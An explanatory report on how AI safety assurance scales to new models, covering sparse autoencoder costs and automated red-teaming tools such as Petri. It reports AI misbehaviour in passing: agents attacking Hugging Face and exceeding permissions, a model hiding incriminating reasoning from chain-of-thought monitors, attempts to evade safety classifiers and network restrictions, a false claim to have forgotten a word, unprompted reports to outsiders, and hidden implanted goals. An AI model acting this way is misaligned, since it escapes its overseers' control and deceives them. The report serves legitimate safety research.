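# Scaling safety methods to new AI models with compute instead of human labor

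## What has to be redone each time a new AI model appears?

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a particular AI model is safe enough for a stated use. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of text and then on many kinds of task. Training produces the weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. New models arrive quickly. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.8*. The new model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, ran to 244 pages.

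Earlier safety findings do not automatically apply to a new model because its weights are different. If the developer trains it from scratch, its internals need not resemble those of the old model, and the two can give the same answer while doing the computation in different places. A researcher who has found units that respond to deception in the old model therefore cannot assume that the same units do so in the new one. More of the internal layout probably survives when a developer continues training from existing weights, but researchers still have to check how much.

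Behavior can change just as much. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the older GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT‑6 Astra did so in none. Assuming the old result still applied would have greatly overestimated how often the new model does this.

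A safeguard can weaken on a new model even when that model is better aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. But Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning, so they are less effective on Astra than on Sol. Smaller reversals are common. Mowshowitz found some backsliding in Opus 4.8 on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), which he attributed to Anthropic removing some training that had encouraged dishonesty.

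Developers do reuse some of the argument they made for earlier models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, Mowshowitz says the company presents its alignment argument as a "delta", listing the claims it made about earlier models and identifying which of them the new model changes. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic left five claims as they were, accepted that greater capability had weakened others, and kept its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks such frequent releases leave little choice, but he worries that the company will dismiss each marginal change in turn. His worry is fair, because small changes can add up to a large one without anyone having argued the case again from the beginning.

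### One model's way through assurance

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the process in some detail. The work has four steps: preparing the tools, running them, interpreting the results, and deciding what to do.

People do most of the work of preparing the tools. They write test scenarios, build the simulated environments and decide what counts as a bad answer. Much of this carries over from one model to the next, but never all of it. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported five tests of hacking capability, two of them new, and added a set of longer conversations about elections. The manual work can be considerable. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the broad alignment test Anthropic applied to an earlier model, reports about 1,150 scenario descriptions, all written by hand.

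Running the tools uses most of the compute. In the same audit, one AI model plays the user and invents the results of the target's actions, while another scores the target on roughly 30 dimensions of behavior. Anthropic runs 2,300 such sessions for each model, or about two per scenario, and no person has to be present. It also tests several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training), which multiplies the computation. Some tests still need people at this step. In an uplift trial, participants attempt a task with the model's help so that researchers can measure how much the model adds to what participants could do alone.

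Someone then has to interpret the results. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests of biological capability, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in that field. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 also caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Anthropic concluded that the model had been trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Reaching that conclusion requires judging why the model acted as it did, not just counting incidents. AI graders already do part of the sorting, but people still make most of these judgments.

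Deciding whether a model crosses a safety threshold takes very little compute. Anthropic determined that Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. On its lower threshold, for known weapons, the company conceded that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses it, and it applied the protections as if Opus 5 had. Mowshowitz says of the later Mythos 5.2 card that such marginal calls remain "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are correct. He objects that Anthropic does not say in advance what result would have changed its mind.

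Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The company says these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because there was not enough time to meet its safety standards.

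The time all this takes is the assurance lag, which runs from when a model first exists to when it has been adequately assured. The starting point is not obvious, because a model exists in usable form before training ends and employees may use it long before the public can. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum lag. A developer would file a fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor and could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. The post predicts that the period will lengthen, because some problems of more capable models are hard to bring out in a short test, such as those that appear only over long tasks or among many cooperating agents.

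### What the next model costs

A compute-scaled method is a safety method that a developer can repeat on a new model mainly by spending more computation, whereas a labor-bound method needs new work by skilled people for each model. The distinction depends only on what has to be repeated for each model, not on how much effort it took to create the method. For example, people spent a great deal of time writing 1,150 scenarios, but testing the next model on them takes only computation. OpenAI similarly reused jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing when it tested Astra. An uplift trial is labor-bound because the participants have to do the task again with each new model.

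When releases come fast, developers are also inclined to drop work that depends on human labor. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable as long as the company has already put in the hours to examine a stronger model properly.

The resources a safety method needs can follow three patterns as models grow. Some methods use a steady share of the model's training compute. If a test suite takes 2% of training compute, for example, it needs more compute with every generation, but a developer with the resources to train the model can also run the tests.

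Other methods need compute that grows faster than training compute. For example, a hypothetical method might examine every pair of units in a network of size *N*, running the model once for each pair. Developers commonly increase the training data in proportion to the network's size, so training compute grows as *N*². The number of pairs also grows as *N*², and each run takes compute proportional to *N*, so the method's total compute grows as *N*³. If training compute rises fivefold, *N* rises by a factor of √5, about 2.2, and the method's compute rises by a factor of about 11.

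The third pattern is that the work takes many hours of skilled labor. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to carry out one pilot assessment. That is roughly 4,000 working hours.

The figures below are invented. They assume that training compute grows fivefold with each generation, that both compute-heavy methods start at 2% of training compute, and that the labor-bound method takes 4,000 hours every time.

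| Generation | Training compute (units) | Steady share | Faster than training compute | Skilled hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) | 4,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 10 (2%) | 22 (4.5%) | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 50 (2%) | 250 (10%) | 4,000 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 250 (2%) | 2,800 (22%) | 4,000 |

A fully automated method can still fail to keep up with new models. By the sixth generation, the pairwise method would cost more than training the model. Long before then, a developer would check only a sample of pairs, which limits the cost but gives up the completeness that made the method attractive.

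The column of skilled hours does not grow, but extra chips do not reduce it. If a new model arrives every six months, four full-time people can do 4,000 hours of work on each. If one arrives every six weeks, the same work needs about 17 people, and people with the right skills are hard to find quickly. The hours needed per model may also rise, because longer and more intricate output probably takes longer to check. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, expert graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

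Most real methods mix these patterns. Sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into nameable pieces, use compute to find the pieces and people to interpret them. Automated audits run on compute, but their graders need checking. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises developers to validate AI grading systems against human experts. Tests can also go out of date. In the same post, Anthropic says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on tests "someone built". OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on Astra but also needed a new suite of alignment evaluations.

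The table leaves out some uses of compute. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. The amount depends on how much customers use the model rather than on how much compute went into training it.

### The plan to turn compute into safety

If skilled people are scarce, an obvious goal is to have computers do the skilled work. In 2022, Jan Leike, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a version of this, which he called a minimal viable product for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He proposed building one system that was aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, rather than seeking a complete solution.

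Leike argued that alignment researchers had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so automating their work would let an organization turn compute, and therefore money, into progress. The system would not need to surpass the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. People would then pick out the good proposals, which Leike thought was often easier than coming up with them. The argument depends largely on this step, because more proposals are no help if people cannot tell good ones from bad ones, although Leike pointed out that this would be just as much of an obstacle for ideas that humans produce. He also acknowledged that empirical alignment research resembles other machine learning research, so a system that could automate it might speed up AI progress in general at least as much as it speeds up alignment research.

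OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in a model's internals. It would test these checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. OpenAI gave the project four years and 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

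The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of compute. If OpenAI's total compute later grew fivefold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 4% of the new total. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that its allocation never came close to the promised level and that leadership routinely turned down its requests for more. One said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

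Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work. By then the team had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it had not built the automated researcher. The team's end is weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked, because OpenAI never supplied the compute the plan depended on. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, responded to Leike's criticism by promising safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of the models then in development, and such testing has to be repeated for every release.

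## What does dictionary learning cost on a new model, and what does it leave undone?

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on dictionary learning, among other methods. It trains a second network to express a model's internal activity as combinations of a few items from a large learned set. Each item is called a feature, and many features match a concept that a person can name, such as a bridge, a programming error or a scam email.

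Researchers need the second network because a model's internal activity is hard to read directly. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents each concept as a pattern across the whole list, and the patterns overlap, so it can represent many more concepts than there are numbers. This works because only a few concepts matter at any moment. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses the concept of relativity when the text is about Einstein, but probably not when it is about omelettes.

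### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Researchers most often do this with a network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. They first run the model on billions of tokens of text and record its activations at one place. Each token gives a vector **x**. In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion weights, **x** has about 3,500 numbers.

The SAE's encoder then turns **x** into a much longer list, with one number *fᵢ* for each feature *i* in the dictionary. It multiplies **x** by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset, and sets any negative result to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from this list:

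**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f_M* **d**_*M*

Here **x̂** is the reconstruction, **b** is a learned offset, *M* is the number of features, and **d***ᵢ* is the direction that stands for feature *i*. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the tokens:

*Loss* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f_M*)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*, which the researcher chooses. Suppose *λ* is 0.1. A description that uses three features with activations 2, 1 and 1 and leaves a squared error of 0.2 has a loss of 0.6. One that uses 40 features at 0.3 each and leaves a squared error of 0.05 has a loss of 1.25, so training favors the shorter description. Researchers also fix the length of each direction or include it in the penalty. Otherwise training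 could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

As a side effect, this penalty pushes all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations for each token. The Gemma Scope SAEs use a learned threshold for each feature and a penalty on the number of active features.

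Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). Fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues later reduced the share of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features.

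Researchers can test whether a feature affects behavior by forcing its activation up or down while the model runs. The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that responds to errors in code. When the team forced it high, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they forced it strongly negative on code with a real bug, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that some features are part of how the model works and not just patterns that accompany a topic.

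### What Gemma Scope cost

A new model produces different activations, so a developer has to collect them and train the SAEs again. The code and most of the settings carry over. Google DeepMind's figures on the resources needed for collection and training are the most useful published, because they cover SAEs trained on almost every part of its open models instead of one layer.

The first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The share for the 9B model alone was lower, because the 15% also covers work on the smaller Gemma 2 2B and a few layers of a 27B model. The share would be lower still if the training figure included the compute used to generate the "distillation labels" from which Gemma 2 9B learned.

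Training a single SAE takes little compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to work out that training one with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens takes about a day on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. The total compute is large because the team trained SAEs at three places in every layer, with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, and released more than 2,000 of them.

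Storing the activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 14 kilobytes per token, so 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes. The team kept the activations on disk because it calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. This also let the researchers retrain an SAE with new settings whenever they wanted.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and training more than a trillion SAE parameters. The announcement does not include the amount of compute used. Even the 27B model is probably small compared with the leading commercial models, whose sizes are mostly secret.

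### Following a computation across layers

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, but the model's computation runs through many layers. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes other kinds of dictionary. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the model's processing blocks from the block's input, using a small number of features, so it describes a step of the computation. A crosscoder learns from the activations of several layers at once, so one feature can represent a concept spread across them. Cross-layer transcoders combine the two ideas. Researchers use them to trace circuits, which still takes many hours of human work.

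The compute needed to train these dictionaries can grow with the square of the number of layers. If every layer has its own features, and each feature can help reconstruct its own layer and all later ones, the decoder needs a block of weights for each pairing of a feature's layer with a layer it helps reconstruct. A model with 26 layers has 351 of these pairs, and one with 52 layers has 1,378, nearly four times as many.

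Most of that work is multiplying by zero, because only a few features are active on any token. Sparse kernels are low-level programs that skip the zeros. If 150 features are active across the whole network, the decoder processes only those 150, each of which contributes at most once to each layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that with such kernels the compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The encoder still has to evaluate every feature to find out which ones are active, which limits the saving. For ordinary SAEs, Gao and colleagues put the greatest possible gain at about sixfold.

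Even with sparse kernels, the number of weights in the dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team had to split them over many devices. The team trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For every size, it trained crosscoders that cover four selected layers.

### Bigger dictionaries and bigger models

For a given model, the compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens. Larger dictionaries also need more tokens. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew as about *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of features. Compute therefore grows as about *n*^1.65, so training ten times as many features takes about 45 times as much compute.

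Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the reconstruction error on GPT-4 activations. When 32 features are active per token, it comes to approximately:

*Error* = 1.49 *n*^(−0.163) + 0.20

An error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. The table combines this formula with the growth in compute.

| Features | Predicted error | Compute, relative to the first row |
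|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 31 |
| 17 million | 0.30 | 3,000 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.25 | 2.9 million |

The last row goes far beyond anything the team trained and is only a rough guide. At this level of sparsity, an error of 0.20 remains however many features the dictionary has. Allowing more active features would reduce the error but make each token's description longer and harder to read.

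How much an error of this size matters depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE and measured how well the model still predicted text. By one common measure the SAE preserved 98.2% of the performance, but that measure uses wiping out the layer's activations as its baseline, which does enormous damage. The researchers preferred to measure how much training compute it would take to produce a model that predicts text equally badly, which was 10% of GPT-4's. The dictionary's reconstruction of that layer was missing whatever makes GPT-4 better than a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

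Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. If a developer kept the dictionary the same size from one model to the next, dictionary learning would use a shrinking share of training compute, but the dictionary would describe less of each new model. Keeping the quality constant takes more compute each time. Nobody has published a measurement of this increase for the largest models of 2026.

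### Would a complete dictionary cost more than the model?

When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results, it said that the compute needed to find a full set of features with its methods would "vastly exceed" the compute used to train the model. Gaps in the dictionaries support this. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in its largest SAE. Concepts that came up more often in the training data were more likely to have their own features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features, while the largest SAE had about 12 million.

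A rough calculation supports Anthropic's statement. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, a billion-feature SAE would have about 7 trillion weights, nearly 800 times as many as the model. Even with the full sixfold saving from sparse kernels, training the SAE would take about 130 times as much compute per token as training the model. If the model had trained on 8 trillion tokens, the SAE would use as much compute as the model's entire training after only 60 billion tokens, in which the rare concept would appear about 60 times. The million-feature SAEs in Gemma Scope were each trained on 16 billion tokens. If the number of tokens needed grows with the number of features as it did for GPT-4, a billion features would need about 1.4 trillion tokens. That would take more than 20 times the compute used to train the model, for an SAE that covers one place in one layer.

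So Anthropic's statement looks right for the methods of 2024, though it is an estimate. The researchers also didn't know roughly how many features Claude contains, and doubted that "all the features" was the right way to frame the question. A dictionary can also represent a concept without giving it its own feature. For instance, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

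For safety work, the order in which an SAE finds features may matter more than how many it finds. An SAE learns common concepts first, so a feature for a harmful tendency that affects a model only in unusual situations would probably be among the last it learns, unless researchers deliberately include such situations in the SAE's training data.

### What carries over to the next model

A developer can save compute when the new model is a modified version of an old one. Chat models are the usual example, because developers make them by training a base model further on conversations. McDougall and colleagues took the SAEs they had trained on the base versions of Gemma 3 and trained them further on conversations to produce SAEs for the chat versions. They say this speeds up training, and it also makes the two dictionaries easy to compare. Earlier DeepMind work had found that most features carry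 over from a base model to its chat version. A developer that trains a new model from scratch has no such starting point.

Crosscoders can also be used to compare models. Researchers run two models on the same text and join the activations of both, instead of joining the activations of several layers. Each feature then has one direction for the old model and one for the new. The models probably share the concept if both directions are strong, but the feature may be new if the old model's direction is close to zero. An analyst who has already studied the old model could then focus on the new features, much as Anthropic's system cards focus on the claims that a new model changes.

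Comparing two models with a crosscoder saves people's time more than it saves compute, since the developer still has to run both models and train the crosscoder. The crosscoder also has the same kinds of gaps as any other dictionary. If it never learns a rare concept that exists only in the new model, the comparison will not show that concept.

### Labeling millions of features

Training an SAE produces feature directions but doesn't label them. Someone has to read examples of text on which each feature is active and work out what they have in common. At five minutes per feature, labeling the roughly 30 million features of the first Gemma Scope would take a person 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years.

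In 2023, researchers at OpenAI led by Steven Bills proposed giving the job to GPT-4. The model read text that strongly activated a unit of the network and wrote an explanation of the unit. They scored the explanation by having GPT-4 use it alone to predict how active the unit would be on other text. This was expensive, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced five cheaper ways of scoring in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In one of them, detection, a judge model sees an explanation and a set of passages and picks out the passages on which the feature should be active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that this approach, combined with the use of open models, is about 150 times cheaper.

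*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports using this pipeline to label 540 features of a small Llama model for about $50, with $5 spent on writing the explanations and $45 on checking them by scoring. At the same rate, explaining 30 million features would cost about $280,000, and scoring the explanations would cost another $2.5 million. A large developer could afford that, and prices may have fallen since.

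Most researchers score only a sample of features. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o rate 100 features from each SAE, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used 1,000. Sampling is a sensible way to compare two training methods, but a safety team cannot use it to determine whether the label on a particular feature is right.

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, gives the judge 14 passages for each feature. Two activate the feature as strongly as any text found, two come from a sample weighted towards stronger activations, and ten are random. Since most features are rarely active, a judge that always answered "none" would be right about ten times out of 14, or 71%. A score of 80% is only about nine percentage points higher than that.

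Gao and colleagues found a more specific fault in the 2023 method. One feature responded to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" scored well because the method gave too little weight to the many times the word appears without activating the feature. They expected this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific.

Comparisons between language model judges and people are fairly encouraging. SAEBench cites a finding by Paulo and colleagues that language models' judgments correlate with those of humans, and Route SAE found that GPT-4o's ratings of 100 features mostly differed from human ratings by less than two points. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which also used GPT-4o, still validated the ratings against human annotators. Its 100 features had already passed a filter, so its average score is weak evidence about the rest of the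 dictionary. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, and newer judges would probably do better.

Even when a feature's label is correct, a safety team learns only part of what it wants to know. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when its example features were strongly active, the matching concept was almost always present. The researchers had much more trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. A "deception" feature that stays inactive throughout a test is reassuring only if it would have responded to deception, and usually nobody knows how often it would. An active feature is ambiguous too, because the model may be reading about lies, or considering whether a user is lying, without lying itself.

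### The dispute over usefulness

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers using SAE features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. The probes also needed far less compute. The team said it would give SAE research a lower priority, which was a serious setback for that research because the same team had built Gemma Scope.

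Defenders of SAEs can reply that a probe finds only what someone already knows to look for, because it needs labeled examples of each concept. An SAE produces millions of features from one training run. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a case where this helped. The team asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed that it had, although its design makes that impossible. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflict, which they would not have thought to look for, was active just before the false answer. When they raised the feature to twice its normal maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

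The same researchers also built simple probes from the handful of examples they had used to find their features. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer the model as intended. They said it was not yet clear whether features had a compelling advantage over probes in practice.

These results are compatible. If a developer knows which behavior it is worried about and can collect examples, the DeepMind results favor a probe. The argument for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what the problem is, a case that assurance also has to cover. But gaps in the dictionary also do the most harm in that case, because an analyst looking for an unknown problem cannot tell that its feature is missing.

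Work on SAEs has continued. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applied the training and labeling methods to diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing them one at a time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that the usual scores overlook features that mix several meanings or duplicate each other. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its negative results. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues say they are now less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE and more interested in using existing ones to debug strange behavior and study circuits. They add that researchers still do not agree on how to measure SAE quality, and their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

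## How far can automated red-teaming replace testing by people?

Red-teaming means looking for inputs or situations in which a model behaves badly. It requires only the model's answers, not its activations, so developers don't have to retrain anything for a new model. People used to do most of the work, which involves building test environments, running the model and reading the transcripts. In automated red-teaming, AI systems do much of this. Developers use automated red-teaming in alignment audits, systematic searches for hidden goals or other unwanted tendencies in a model.

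### From a seed to a flagged transcript

The best-documented tool is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. An audit starts with a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of a situation and what to look for in it (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). In one example, the model being tested (the target) gives investment advice at a wealth management firm. In the client files, it finds a notice that from the next day it will be instructed to favor high-risk investments, which earn the firm more in fees. The audit tests whether the target does anything to protect its current goals.

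A second model, the auditor, turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), plays the user, and invents the tools the target can use and the results they return. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. Each seed has its own auditor, so hundreds of conversations can run at once.

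A third model, the judge, scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or resisting shutdown. It has to quote the relevant passages before writing its summary, which made it much less likely to invent details. A person then sorts the transcripts by score, reads the worst ones, and decides whether the behavior is real and whether it matters. Reading them often gives the person an idea for a better seed for the next round.

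In one case, Anthropic found that models placed inside fictional companies sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Agents ran all the conversations, but researchers read the transcripts, noticed the pattern, and thought of four factors that might explain it. They then used Petri to test each factor, and found that models working on their own reported to outsiders much more often than models that answered to a user.

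Petri also saves a lot of engineering time. Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. With Petri, they rebuilt it in about 15 minutes. They already knew which test they wanted, though, so the comparison leaves out the time it took to come up with the test.

### Which parts go out of date

To audit a new model with Petri, a tester changes the name of the target and runs the same command. The seeds, the auditor and the scoring rubric can stay the same, so this part of the work scales with compute rather than human labor. *Running Audits*, a guide from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, includes a short script that audits six models in one go. The guide advises testers to look at differences between models, because the absolute scores mean little. If testers change the rubric, they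 have to rerun the audit on every model they want to compare.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says a full default audit uses more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each, and takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend". A rough estimate of that spend is a little under $500, assuming that each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor rereads the whole conversation every turn, the target reads about as much, and tokens cost $3 per million. Over 30 turns, the auditor would read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 465,000 tokens, so the two models would read about 160 million tokens across 170 seeds. On the same assumptions, an audit with 2,100 conversations would cost about $6,000. Limiting conversations to 15 turns would cut the number of tokens read to about a quarter. Even if these estimates are several times too low, the cost is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model.

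The seeds take more human effort to keep up to date. A seed tests for something its author thought of, and new models can do things that nobody had reason to test before. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds in January. Some cover collusion between agents, and others cover situations where the target can call on another model with no safety constraints. Anthropic's researchers say they spend most of their time on seeds brainstorming, including about behaviors that may only matter in more capable models. Ideas also come from real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face that led to OpenAI's permissions test.

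Old seeds also need revising, partly because newer models more often recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic revised its existing seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and making the opportunities for bad behavior less obvious. Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought these models had probably missed or ignored the opportunities. A lower score after such a revision may therefore not mean better behavior, and testers need to rerun older models on the new seeds before comparing results.

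The invented surroundings need the same attention. In March 2026 Anthropic gave the auditor a collection of real system prompts and tool definitions to work from. Petri 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can now run the target with its real system prompt, inside the software it normally runs in. This makes the tests more realistic, but someone has to update the material whenever the product changes.

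AI systems may come to write more of the seeds. In 2025 Anthropic judged that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying ones that a person had written. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, so that judgment may be out of date. Anthropic has also published abstractive red-teaming, a method that automatically searches for categories of user request that reliably make a model act out of character, though a person must still define what that character should be.

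### Three agents and what they missed

Petri grew out of earlier work, including three auditing agents that Anthropic described in July 2025. Anthropic tested them on models in which researchers had implanted a problem. Because the researchers knew what the problem was, they could measure how often an agent found it. This rate is hard to measure for human auditors, who can't audit the same model afresh once they know the answer, whereas an agent can start afresh as often as the researchers like.

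The first agent, the investigator, had to discover a goal that researchers had trained a model to hide. Anthropic had earlier given four teams of human researchers the same task. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to examine its internals. Under realistic conditions, it found the goal in 13% of runs. It often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

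Extra compute clearly helped. If runs succeed independently 13% of the time, at least one in a batch of ten will succeed about 75% of the time, but the agent combining the results still has to recognize the correct answer among nine or so wrong ones. The 42% may also somewhat overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, although it took steps to avoid tuning the agent too closely to the game. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, and an outside tester who can only chat with a model would have neither.

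The second agent builds tests for behaviors that a researcher names, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It designs the test, writes the code, runs it and analyzes the results. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the implanted behavior from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors, which are probably also the hardest for people to test for.

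The third agent, which Anthropic built for its assessment of Claude 4, holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and collects whatever seems worrying, rather than looking for a particular behavior. It found seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviors to find, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

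### Whether the judge agrees with people

If the judge model's scores were unreliable, people would have to read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long. To test consistency, Anthropic had the same judge score the same transcripts twice. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores also differed between judges, with GPT-5 rating several of OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. These comparisons don't measure whether the judges' scores match those people would give.

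Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Bloom* for a companion tool to Petri. Bloom measures how often a model shows one chosen behavior, whereas Petri explores many. One agent works out what the behavior involves, and another invents scenarios that might bring it out. An agent then plays through these scenarios with the target model, and a judge scores the results. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

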